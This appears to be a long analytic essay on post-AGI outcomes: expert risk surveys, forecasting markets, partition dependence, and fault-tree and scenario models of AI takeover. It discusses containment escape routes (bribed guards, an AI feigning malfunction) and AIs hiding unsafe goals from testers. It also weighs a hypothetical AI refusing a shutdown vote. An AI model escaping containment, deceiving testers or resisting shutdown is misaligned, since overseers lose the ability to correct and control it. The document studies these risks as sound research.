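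The method of combining wishes can be just as important. Suppose delegates representing everyone's wishes negotiate, and if they can't agree, the AI makes a randomly chosen person dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim, while any other dictator would create a world worth +1. For the 99%, a failed negotiation is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they should accept any deal worth zero, even one that gives the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for not creating hell. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and accepts that it rules out random dictatorship as the fallback.

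Arbital would count only living humans, including children and people who have never heard of AI, because the living are the ones who might fight over being left out, and they can choose on reflection to include the dead or animals. A commenter replied that this isn't an obvious compromise. A rich person might want votes weighted by present influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, so they might not keep the peace.

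### Five clusters of positive visions

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups hopeful proposals into five clusters, one of which includes coherent extrapolated volition.

| Cluster | Central idea | Key assumption | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation through abundance** | People become so rich, and deals so easy to make, that fighting no longer pays | Nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage first, and defence is cheaper than attack | A last scramble for power before abundance arrives |
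| **Liberal pluralism** | Groups live by their own values, and anyone can leave | People can leave even when a much stronger power wants to keep them | Who enforces the right to leave |
| **Waypoint futures** | Humanity keeps its options open until it understands better what is worth having | Learning more is worth the delay | Making the world safe may itself require irreversible decisions |
| **Bargains with AI successors** | Humans get a limited part of the universe and AIs get the rest | Humans have leverage, or AIs have another reason to agree | Why far stronger AIs would make the deal and keep it |
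| **Preference extrapolation** | AI works out what people would want on reflection | It can do this without distorting their wishes | Nobody can easily check the result |

Abundance discourages war mainly among powers that care less about each extra unit of wealth as they get richer. Suppose two powers each own half the world's wealth, and a war would leave the winner with everything and the loser with one unit. A power that values every unit equally gains from fighting if its chance of winning exceeds 44% when the world has 10 units, or 50% when it has 10,000. A power that values every doubling of its wealth equally needs a chance above 70% with 10 units and 92% with 10,000. Relying on abundance to prevent war could therefore fail if even one power values every unit equally.

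Pluralism has a different weakness, which is that someone has to be able to overrule a community that won't let its members leave, and nobody can be free to leave that enforcer's reach. As for bargains, humans can't know whether an AI will keep its promise unless they can read its mind, and if they can read it that well, they could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need a bargain.

The clusters also differ in whom the AI serves, though the post doesn't sort them that way. With abundance, AIs can negotiate for particular people or groups. Pluralism also needs an enforcer that serves the shared rules rather than any one community. A waypoint future needs AI that serves people who haven't yet decided what they want, while under preference extrapolation it serves people as they would be after reflection. In a bargain, the AIs can serve themselves, so humans might do well even if no AI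 is aligned with them.

The post describes the clusters as "combinable ingredients" rather than competing options, so a future can belong to several of them. Abundance could give pluralist communities enough room to live apart, and a waypoint period could end in a bargain. This overlap would be a fault in a typology but is reasonable in a list of ingredients. Some clusters still conflict. Centralized extrapolation lets an AI determine everyone's values, an authority that liberal pluralists think nobody should have. The two approaches could lead to the same world if most people would choose pluralism on reflection, but their supporters would disagree about who was entitled to choose it.

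The post also distinguishes visions that name a destination from those that name a "generator", a process meant to produce good outcomes. A bargain is a destination because it fixes who gets what. Pluralism is a generator because it doesn't specify how the communities will live. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition as a process too, though it may sound like a destination. Generators suit people who don't yet know what to aim for, but they still involve permanent commitments. A right to leave gives little protection if the next government can repeal it, but making it impossible to repeal lets one generation bind all later ones. As a partial solution, the post suggests a constitution that is hard but not impossible to amend.

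Most of the visions also leave out the period before they take effect, when it is still undecided who will hold power. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* bluntly describes the best available plan as basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Until a vision takes effect, AI will serve whoever already controls it, which may be none of the principals described in these visions.

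### One power, many beneficiaries

The number of top-level powers doesn't determine whom AI serves.

| | AI serves everyone | AI serves a small elite |
|---|---|---|
| **One power at the top** | A world authority uses AI to help the poorest people first | A small group rules after a worldwide coup |
| **Several powers** | Each country has an AI that serves all its residents | Each country has an AI that obeys its ruling family |

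All four worlds are coherent, so whom the AI serves is a separate axis from polarity. For example, a treaty that preserved several powers wouldn't help the residents of a country whose AI obeys one family. The two axes are still connected, because a worldwide coup would reduce both the number of powers and the number of people AI serves.

"Serves everyone" also has two meanings in this table. Under a world authority, a single AI has to weigh everyone's interests against one another. With several powers, each AI serves its own country and can ignore foreigners, so everyone is served only because every country has an AI. People in a country with a weak AI may then do badly in every negotiation. If all the AIs instead served humanity as a whole and acted together, the world might count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, which allows for a singleton created by shared values.

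### Following orders or acting well

An AI that follows instructions will help with a coup if its principal asks, while an AI with good values of its own would refuse. Gabriel contrasts a similar pair of designs. In one, the AI is a tool that a principal directs continuously and coherently. In the other, nobody can direct the AI that closely, perhaps because it works too fast, so it has to make more moral decisions itself.

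It is hard to say whom the second kind of AI serves. Calling good values its principal stretches the term, because values can't give an order, notice a mistake or dismiss the AI. Gabriel also points out that designers can only align an AI with somebody's *beliefs* about value. If those beliefs come from its programmers, they are in a sense still its principals, even if they never give it another order. If the AI forms its own beliefs and acts on them, it has no principal, though it might still be very good for people.

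Suppose citizens vote to switch off an AI because of a false rumour. An obedient AI shuts down, but one that acts on its own values may calculate that shutting down would lead to a million deaths, and refuse. If it is right, its refusal saves those people. If its values are subtly wrong, the citizens have lost their chance to correct them, and the AI would give them the same explanation in either case. This is a strong reason to want an AI to obey at least shutdown orders, though such obedience also lets a plotter switch off an AI that refuses to join a coup.

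Many designs would mix the two. Gabriel suggests that people could direct an AI within moral limits, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. The user is then the principal for most decisions, while whoever wrote the limits has final authority over the rest. If the AI is a superintelligence, the people who wrote those limits could matter more than all its users.

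Yudkowsky's example of Fred shows how hard it is to set such limits. Yudkowsky thinks other humans should accept Fred's decision if he has heard their argument and still disagrees, because people predict one another badly and like to meddle. But Yudkowsky wouldn't give Fred a genie that warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway. An AI built on this view would sometimes have to overrule Fred based on a prediction of what he would think if he knew more, and Fred couldn't check that prediction.

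## Outcome categories in expert surveys and forecasting questions

In the best-known surveys of AI researchers, each respondent divides 100% probability among five categories for how good or bad advanced AI will be for humanity as a whole: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These categories don't show how outcomes differ between groups of people. For example, an AI that obeys one ruling family might be extremely good for the family and extremely bad for everybody else.

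Most of the data come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Respondents to its survey are told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers therefore exclude doubt about whether people will ever build such machines. They also cover no fixed period, because the question is about the impact "in the long run".

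Respondents who divide probability among several outcomes can express both hope and worry. In the 2023 survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Other pollsters have each person pick a single category, so their results are shares of people rather than average probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 9.7% of 103 researchers in an October 2026 poll expected an extremely negative long-term impact. The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced a similar figure, 9%, but that was the average probability of an extremely bad outcome. If every researcher thought there was a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a good outcome, a poll with single choices would probably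 put extinction at 0%, while averaging the probabilities would give 30%.

### Results from 2014 to 2024

Experts surveyed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) estimated about a one-in-three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This figure combines mildly bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it doesn't show how much of that probability they assigned to human extinction.

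AI Impacts has since run its own survey four times, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The table gives the results for the worst of the five categories in the first three rounds.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 9% |

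*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 2016 medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for five outcomes running from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 80% because each is calculated separately. For example, if three people are each certain of a different one of three outcomes, all three medians are zero. Means always add up to 100%, but a few very worried people can greatly raise the mean for a bad outcome. In both 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was well above the median, which suggests that a minority gave much higher numbers than the typical respondent. In 2023, one in ten gave that outcome 25% or more.

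The 5% figure, though steady, can change with the wording of the question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions another survey that asked a similar but not identical question and got a median of 2%.

About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Critics have suspected that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that she paid respondents to attract people with no special interest, and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as everyone else.

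This makes it unlikely that activists produced the 5%, but the figure may still not be a considered estimate. Someone who has barely thought about a question and wants to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may well write 5%, and would perhaps have written 1% on another day. Grace says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates. She thinks they are still useful because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

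### What the categories join together

"Extremely bad" includes human extinction only as an example, so respondents must decide what else belongs there. One researcher might count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as extremely bad, and another only as bad on balance, because people would still be alive. They would report different numbers while expecting the same future, like the two forecasters who disagreed about whether losing control is a catastrophe.

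The bracketed example can also distort answers. A respondent who would welcome Tegmark's Descendants scenario, in which robot heirs peacefully replace humans, must either rate it "extremely bad" because humans go extinct or ignore the example and rate it good.

At the other end of the scale, "extremely good" is ambiguous about who benefits. The country in the opening example becomes rich through its obedient superintelligence while its neighbours gain nothing. A respondent thinking about humanity's total wealth might call this good, one thinking about the typical person might call it neutral, and one who expects the country to bully its neighbours might call it bad. Because the scale's categories aren't defined by facts about the outcome, the respondents couldn't tell from their answers that they were imagining the same world.

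A separate part of the AI Impacts survey partly fills this gap by asking how much concern eleven specific scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2023, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain people. But as Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario may worry people because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't show which, so nobody can use them to divide up the probability in the five categories.

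### Asking about extinction directly

To find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts also asked each of them one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three were about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
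|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster. A terrorist could also use a perfectly obedient AI to design a virus. Different people answered the two questions, but random assignment should have made the groups alike. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other in 2023, chance alone would produce a gap of this size less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster seem more probable, as a detailed story does.

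The answers to the direct questions are also hard to reconcile with those on the five-part scale. In 2023 the mean probability for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances was 16.2%. The first figure should be the higher one, because "extremely bad" ought to cover everything in the direct questions and possibly more. Respondents using the scale are also told to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which should make disaster likelier. Grace and colleagues compare mainly the medians, which are close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" answers are about extinction or disempowerment. That may be right, but the difference in means shows that the two formats measure somewhat different things.

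Some respondents, such as those who would accept a kind AI ruler, may have counted disempowerment in the direct question without regarding it as extremely bad. For others, the question format may have affected their answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% while the mean for the first direct question rose slightly, so a journalist could have reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers were becoming calmer, depending on the question used.

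The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the first direct question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

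The median had therefore doubled in a year, though the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Medians jump like this when many people answer in round numbers. Across the three direct questions combined, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the overall median would also have been below 10% if a few more had answered 5%. The change in the mean is a better guide to how far opinion moved.

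All these results are now dated, because the newest answers are almost two years old and expectations had been changing quickly. The year by which respondents collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the fourth. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

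How a survey records answers may matter as much as how it words the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which people attending an event at Harvard answered a version of the first direct question by choosing a range instead of writing a number. The median answer before the event was 40–60%, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Most of the difference presumably comes from who chose to attend, but the paper lists the use of ranges as a possible cause.

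Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that found a much larger effect. College graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI, and those who had first seen the odds of some other very unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who had not. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be harder to sway, but a median of 5% from people who saw no such examples deserves some caution.

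### Betting on the five worlds

Forecasting sites also publish probabilities for outcome categories, and these categories describe different worlds. On Metaculus, the probabilities for Futurama, AI-Dystopia and Singularia each changed by less than two percentage points between October and November 2025. AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together made up the remaining probability, about 26%.

In 2025, the odds on the same five worlds differed sharply between two markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The first column below is from *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* in December, and the second is from *Which AI future will we get?* in May.

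| World | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 7% | 30% |

The two markets' probabilities for human extinction differ by a factor of four. But both markets put Futurama at 36% and AI-Dystopia at 9%, and the two worlds with autonomous, self-improving AI add up to 45% in one market and 49% in the other. The traders agreed closely on how far AI would go, which a single "chance of doom" doesn't show. Their disagreement was almost entirely about whether self-improving AI would be good for humanity.

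In a market with real incentives, traders would soon close the gap between the two prices. If both prices had been available on the same day, a trader could have bought Paperclipalypse for 7 in the first market and bet against it for 70 in the second. She would have paid 77 and received 100 whatever happened, as long as both markets resolved the same way. But neither market pays out until 2150, so her gain of 23 would be about 0.2% a year over 125 years, in play money, and she would not live to collect it. One commenter pointed out the arbitrage opportunity and its 120-year wait.

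Even a trader who knew that Singularia was coming would earn only about 0.8% a year by buying it at 38. A trader who bets correctly on Paperclipalypse will never collect, so anyone who cared about the payout would avoid it at almost any price. Traders nevertheless drove it up to 30% in one market, which suggests that they were using their bets to state an opinion. The first market also had only 77 traders, one of whom made a single purchase of 2,000 units, out of about 9,900 ever traded.

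The rules for settling the markets weaken the incentives further. Manifold's moderators will settle the first according to their opinions in 2150. The creator of the second promises to use the market's own prices as a guide to the right answer, unless the prices seem mistaken or manipulated. A trader in that market can therefore profit by guessing what other traders will believe, without thinking about AI. Its creator calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. If none of the five worlds fits, the creator will choose the closest, and a borderline case may pay out as a mixture. The price of Futurama therefore includes the chance of worlds that merely resemble it.

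The Metaculus question closes about a century before Manifold's markets, so the same future could resolve differently on the two sites. A world where AIs are still pretending to be obedient tools in 2049 would count as Futurama on Metaculus, but could become Paperclipalypse before Manifold's markets close. The creator of the first Manifold market thinks 2050 is plausibly too early for a correct answer, but admits that both dates are too late for people who bet for profit. Metaculus rewards forecasters with points and reputation, which are also weak incentives when they arrive 24 years later. One of the Metaculus question's scores will depend only on forecasts as they stood on 25 January 2024, three days after it opened, so that score gives forecasters no reason to update.

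### How the list of options changes the answer

Partition dependence affects both surveys and markets. When people divide 100% among several options, their answers drift towards equal shares, so the probability they give an outcome depends partly on how many options are listed. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who studied the effect in experiments published in 2005, proposed that people start with equal shares and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The effect is weaker among people who know more about the subject.

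The table shows the answers of somebody who has no opinion at all and divides the probability evenly.

| Options offered | Outcome | Even share |
|---|---|---|
| Good, neutral, bad | Bad | 1/3, or 33% |
| The five-part scale | Bad or extremely bad | 2/5, or 40% |
| Aaronson and Barak's five worlds | Human extinction | 1/5, or 20% |
| Tegmark's twelve scenarios | Human extinction | 3/12, or 25% |
| Yes or no | Human extinction | 1/2, or 50% |

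Müller and Bostrom's figure of about one in three for "bad" and "extremely bad" together is therefore a little below the 40% that respondents would give if they knew nothing and split their probability evenly among the five outcomes. On a three-point scale, an even split would give almost exactly one in three. The 2016 median of 20% for a neutral outcome is also suspicious, because it equals an even share and because it is hard to see how machines that outdo humans at everything could leave humanity no better or worse off. But 20% is a round number that people might choose for other reasons.

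How the questions are arranged also affects the forecast, even if the final categories stay the same. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to each question in Aaronson and Barak's tree gives AI-Fizzle 50%, because that branch ends after one question, and gives the other four worlds 12.5% each, because they come after three. If she instead sees the five worlds in a list and splits her probability evenly, each gets 20%. Her estimate of the chance of extinction then rises from 12.5% to 20% without any new information.

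Partition dependence might explain why researchers gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2% when asked directly but "extremely bad" only 9% on the five-part scale. A direct question has two possible answers, so the drift is towards 50%, while on the scale it is towards 20%. In a simple model, a person's answer is

answer = *d* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *d*) × belief,

where *n* is the number of options and *d* is the strength of the drift, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If people believe that the chance of disaster is 5.5% and *d* is 0.24, the model gives 9% with five options and 16.2% with two, exactly as in 2023.

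The match is weaker evidence than it seems, since two adjustable numbers can usually fit two results. The 2022 survey provides a check, because fitting its means of 14% and 15.7% requires a drift of only 0.06 and a belief of nearly 14%. A general habit of mind shouldn't become four times as strong in a year. However, only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, so its mean could easily be three points too low, and correcting that would bring the two years' estimates much closer together. Partition dependence remains a plausible part of the explanation, but these surveys can't show how large a part.

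Breaking one event into many required steps can lower its estimated probability, the opposite of the effect of dividing bad outcomes into many categories. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list ten things that must all happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, including new algorithms, cheap robots, far more chip factories, and no derailment by war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. These range from 16% to 95% and multiply to 0.4%. The judges of the contest they entered had put the probability of the same event between about 10% and 45%.

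Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend their list by arguing that the steps are general enough to cover any likely route to such an AI, and that they adjusted each estimate for the success of earlier steps. Another possible fault is that the estimates drift towards 50%. Suppose the true chance at every step is 90%, so that the whole sequence has a chance of about 35%. A forecaster whose estimates drift a fifth of the way towards 50% will write 82% for each step, which seems a small error, but the product will be about 14%.

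Splitting "extremely bad" into extinction, permanent tyranny and other catastrophes would make the AI Impacts survey much clearer, but it would probably also make the results more pessimistic even if nobody had changed their mind. With seven categories instead of five, a respondent who spread probability evenly would assign 43% to extremely bad outcomes instead of 20%. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings to respondents at random, so it could give half of them five categories and the other half seven. The difference between the two groups' totals for extremely bad outcomes would measure the effect of the split.

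## End states and branching paths

The survey category "extremely bad" and most of Tegmark's scenarios are end states. An event tree shows how such states could come about. It starts with one event, such as the creation of an AI that can improve itself, and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible.

Suppose an AI governs the whole world kindly and nobody can remove it. It may have come to power after a referendum, or after a war that killed a billion people. A list of end states has one entry for both worlds, while a tree of possible paths puts them on branches that split much earlier. A government deciding whether to hold the referendum needs the tree. The list is enough for people wondering whether they would want to live under such an AI, and people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still use it to compare the worlds they hope to reach.

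### Takahashi's branch points

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2018, first published in Japanese) describes four outcomes and the constraints that determine which one occurs.

- In the upper-bound outcome, machines designed by humans never reach human abilities and can't act without instructions.
- In the ecosystem outcome, many autonomous AIs depend on one another. People rely on them too heavily to switch them off, as with the internet today, but some limit keeps any AI from dominating the rest.
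- In the multipolar outcome, an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but something such as a treaty prevents it.
- In the singleton outcome, one superintelligence gains that advantage, which Takahashi defines as having an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents.

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | Whether a machine can handle unexpected situations without instructions |
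| **Self-improvement** | Whether it can design a better version of itself |
| **Energy efficiency** | How much computing it gets from a given amount of energy |
| **Physical infrastructure** | How fast it can develop better hardware, since experiments take time |
| **Relative advantage** | How far ahead it must be to beat its rivals reliably |
| **Locality** | How quickly it can react when its parts are far apart |

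Self-improvement depends largely on whether a mind can be divided into modules. If a design has ten parts with ten possible versions each, an AI that can improve the parts separately has 100 versions to test. If every part affects all the others, it has ten billion combinations.

The energy constraint comes from physics. Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Takahashi estimates from this that an ideal computer would need roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a simple calculation. The brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, using a thousand times as much energy for each one. He concludes that physics allows an affordable machine with the brain's computing power, but that going far beyond it on conventional computers would take a lot of energy. By his figures, though,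 an ideal computer could calculate a million times as fast as a brain on 10 kilowatts, about the power of four electric kettles, so the obstacle is mostly the quality of the hardware.

Gaining an advantage over rivals is hard. To outwit a rival, an AI has to predict the rival's behaviour further ahead than the rival takes to react. If predicting each extra step doubles the computation, an AI with a thousand times the computing power can predict only about ten more steps. A small lead is therefore rarely decisive, but an AI that gets ahead by luck might make its lead permanent before the others catch up, which Takahashi calls a "frozen accident".

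Distance limits how quickly an AI can coordinate its parts, because nothing travels faster than light. If two parts are on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, a question and its answer take at least 133 milliseconds. Takahashi puts the brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds. The AI could station copies of itself around the world to react faster, but the copies might then act on different information.

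The first branch in Takahashi's graph separates the upper-bound outcome from the rest, which can be reached in two ways. Engineers might design a machine with human-like abilities at a realistic cost, or fail at that but build a cruder machine that improves itself. Takahashi suggests measuring autonomy by how long a machine can act without human directions. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines AI agents that already complete some tasks by themselves, though less reliably as the tasks get longer. Because such agents exist, the upper bound is harder to defend than it was in 2018.

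Once machines are autonomous, businesses adopt them because they save money, and people and machines soon depend on one another. The result is an ecosystem if the other constraints hold; otherwise, a singleton becomes possible. The last branch may depend on whether designers can limit the AIs' tendency to acquire resources. An AI could become a singleton by taking over most of the world's computing power, or by improving its own hardware so quickly that its lead grows exponentially. To take over the computing power, it would have to overcome its rivals and the delays that distance causes.

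Takahashi remarks that the multipolar outcome could count as a subcategory of the ecosystem outcome, since it is an ecosystem of superintelligences. The only difference is that in the multipolar world one of them might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, so this outcome is arguably not an end state. The two worlds could look exactly alike to their inhabitants, so there would be no reason to separate them in a list of end states, but there is reason to separate them in a tree because different things can happen next.

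The graph also rests on assumptions that favour some branches. Takahashi assumes that inventions spread to everybody after a certain time and that imbalances of power even out, which leaves accidents as an important route to a singleton. Anyone who expects a leader's advantage to keep growing would reject these assumptions. The graph also has no branches for how people fare.

### Working back from a disaster

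Takahashi works forwards from the present. Safety engineers also use fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its causes. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), they often combine the two approaches, using a forward tree to follow an accident and fault trees to find out how each safety system meant to stop it could fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues trace the large-scale use of both kinds of tree to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors.

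Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that seizes control and causes a global disaster. Six conditions must all hold:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Somebody builds an AI that can start this process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
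4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but hypothetical ones show how the structure is useful. If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of disaster is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Halving the chance of any single condition cuts this to 13%. A government could therefore work on whichever condition is easiest to change, without deciding which one is the real cause.

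The conditions can conflict, however. Building a self-improving AI early might make its growth slower and easier to contain, because hardware would be weaker, but it would leave researchers less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

Barrett and Baum don't always know how the branches join. They list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including goals that stay the same and openness to correction. One measure might be enough, or all four might be necessary. Barrett and Baum mark the join "AND/OR?", which is more honest than choosing one. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the designers fail 6% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second, so how the branches join can matter more than the probabilities assigned to them.

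The choice of disaster also limits what the tree covers. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. A dictator who does terrible harm with an obedient AI falls outside the tree too, because the AI hasn't seized control from anyone.

More detail doesn't always help. Barrett and Baum combine three ways humans might try to make an AI's goals safe, five ways each could fail, and two periods in which the failure could happen, giving 30 end points. Encouraging safety research could affect each one differently, so evaluating that one policy would mean estimating 30 effects. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that so much detail may give "a false sense of accuracy" when the evidence is thin.

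Most current risk models also treat their steps as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI clever enough to escape containment would probably also be good at hiding unsafe goals from its testers. If containment and testing each fail 10% of the time, they fail together 1% of the time when the failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time when the same skill defeats both. Six conditions form 15 pairs that could be connected in this way.

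A tree that leaves out some routes to disaster gives only a lower limit on the risk, so it can't show that an AI is safe. Barrett and Baum add branches marked "other", which show that something is missing but don't help anyone estimate how much. A rough tree can still be useful, because two teams that disagree widely about the size of a risk may agree on which precaution reduces it most.

### One ending, five routes

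In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) consider one ending, the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort the paths to it by who intends the killing, with an example of each.

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| **Nobody** | Machines gain most of the world's money and votes, farmland becomes solar farms, and most people starve |
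| **States** | Drones with automatic orders to retaliate turn small border violations into a world war |
| **Institutions** | A robotics company fighting governments releases a deadly germ and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
| **Individuals** | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations until they get it right |
| **AI** | AIs win power in a war, keep the survivors content, and later use them as raw material |

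A scenario may fit several categories. For instance, a state might order an AI to destroy an enemy, and the AI might use the order to kill everybody for reasons of its own. Critch and Tsimerman assign each scenario to the earliest category it fits, so this one belongs under "States". The rule removes all double counting, an advantage over maps that list overlapping routes as separate dots.

But the order of the rows then affects the results. Suppose that, of ten scenarios, four involve only states that intend to kill, three involve only AIs that do, and three involve both. The rule assigns seven to states and three to AIs. If the AI row came first, AIs would have six and states four, so the split doesn't show where the danger comes from. For choosing precautions, it would be better to record every row that a scenario fits, because when both states and AIs intend to kill, removing either intention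 might prevent the deaths.

"Intent" also needs interpretation. Critch and Tsimerman follow a legal doctrine under which a person who sets out to murder one victim and kills many is responsible for murdering them all. A state that wanted to destroy only its enemy therefore counts as having intended the whole disaster. In their example for AI, humans also fight a world war over whether to accept the AIs' rule, so a reader who blamed that war for most of the deaths could move the example to an earlier row.

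The taxonomy deliberately excludes extinction through falling birth rates, so it does not cover Tegmark's Descendants scenario, even though humans go extinct in that scenario too.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two questions that are easy to run together, whether AI causes a catastrophe and whether humanity reaches a permanent bad ending. Catastrophes can be survivable, and people could lose power permanently without one. The probability of a permanent bad ending is

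*P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(bad ending without a catastrophe),

where *Q* is the chance of avoiding every such ending after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 20% chance, *Q* is 90%, and a bad ending without a catastrophe has a 5% chance, the total is 2% + 5%, or 7%. A government that planned only for sudden disasters would then be ignoring most of the risk.

### How long an end state lasts

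Extinction lasts without any effort, but people would have to keep a superintelligence captive or enforce a worldwide ban year after year. If an arrangement has the same chance *r* of failing each year (a constant hazard rate), its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Yearly risk of failure | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
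| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An arrangement has even odds of lasting ten thousand years only if its yearly risk of failure stays below about 0.007%, or one in 14,000. If it depends on confining a superintelligence, that figure has to cover every means of escape, including theft, a bribed guard and an AI that pretends to malfunction so that somebody opens the box. If ten countries each hold one and a single escape is fatal, each country's yearly risk has to be about ten times lower.

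Nobody could confirm such reliability from experience. A century without an escape would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.007% would take about 43,000 years without one.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that permanent safety is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because a self-modifying AI can always store parts of its code somewhere else, so no guarantee about its properties can last. If he is right, the yearly risk is never zero, but his argument doesn't rule out a risk too small to matter over any period people care about.

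A ban has an advantage over confinement because a breach of the ban isn't necessarily the end. Suppose somebody makes a serious attempt to build a superintelligence in 5% of years, and inspectors stop 99% of attempts in time. The yearly risk is 0.05%, which gives the ban a 95% chance of lasting a century but less than a 1% chance of lasting ten thousand years. For even odds over the longer period, inspectors would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts. People might also repeal the ban because they changed their minds, and a supporter of self-government may not regard that as a failure.

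### Why the yearly risk may change

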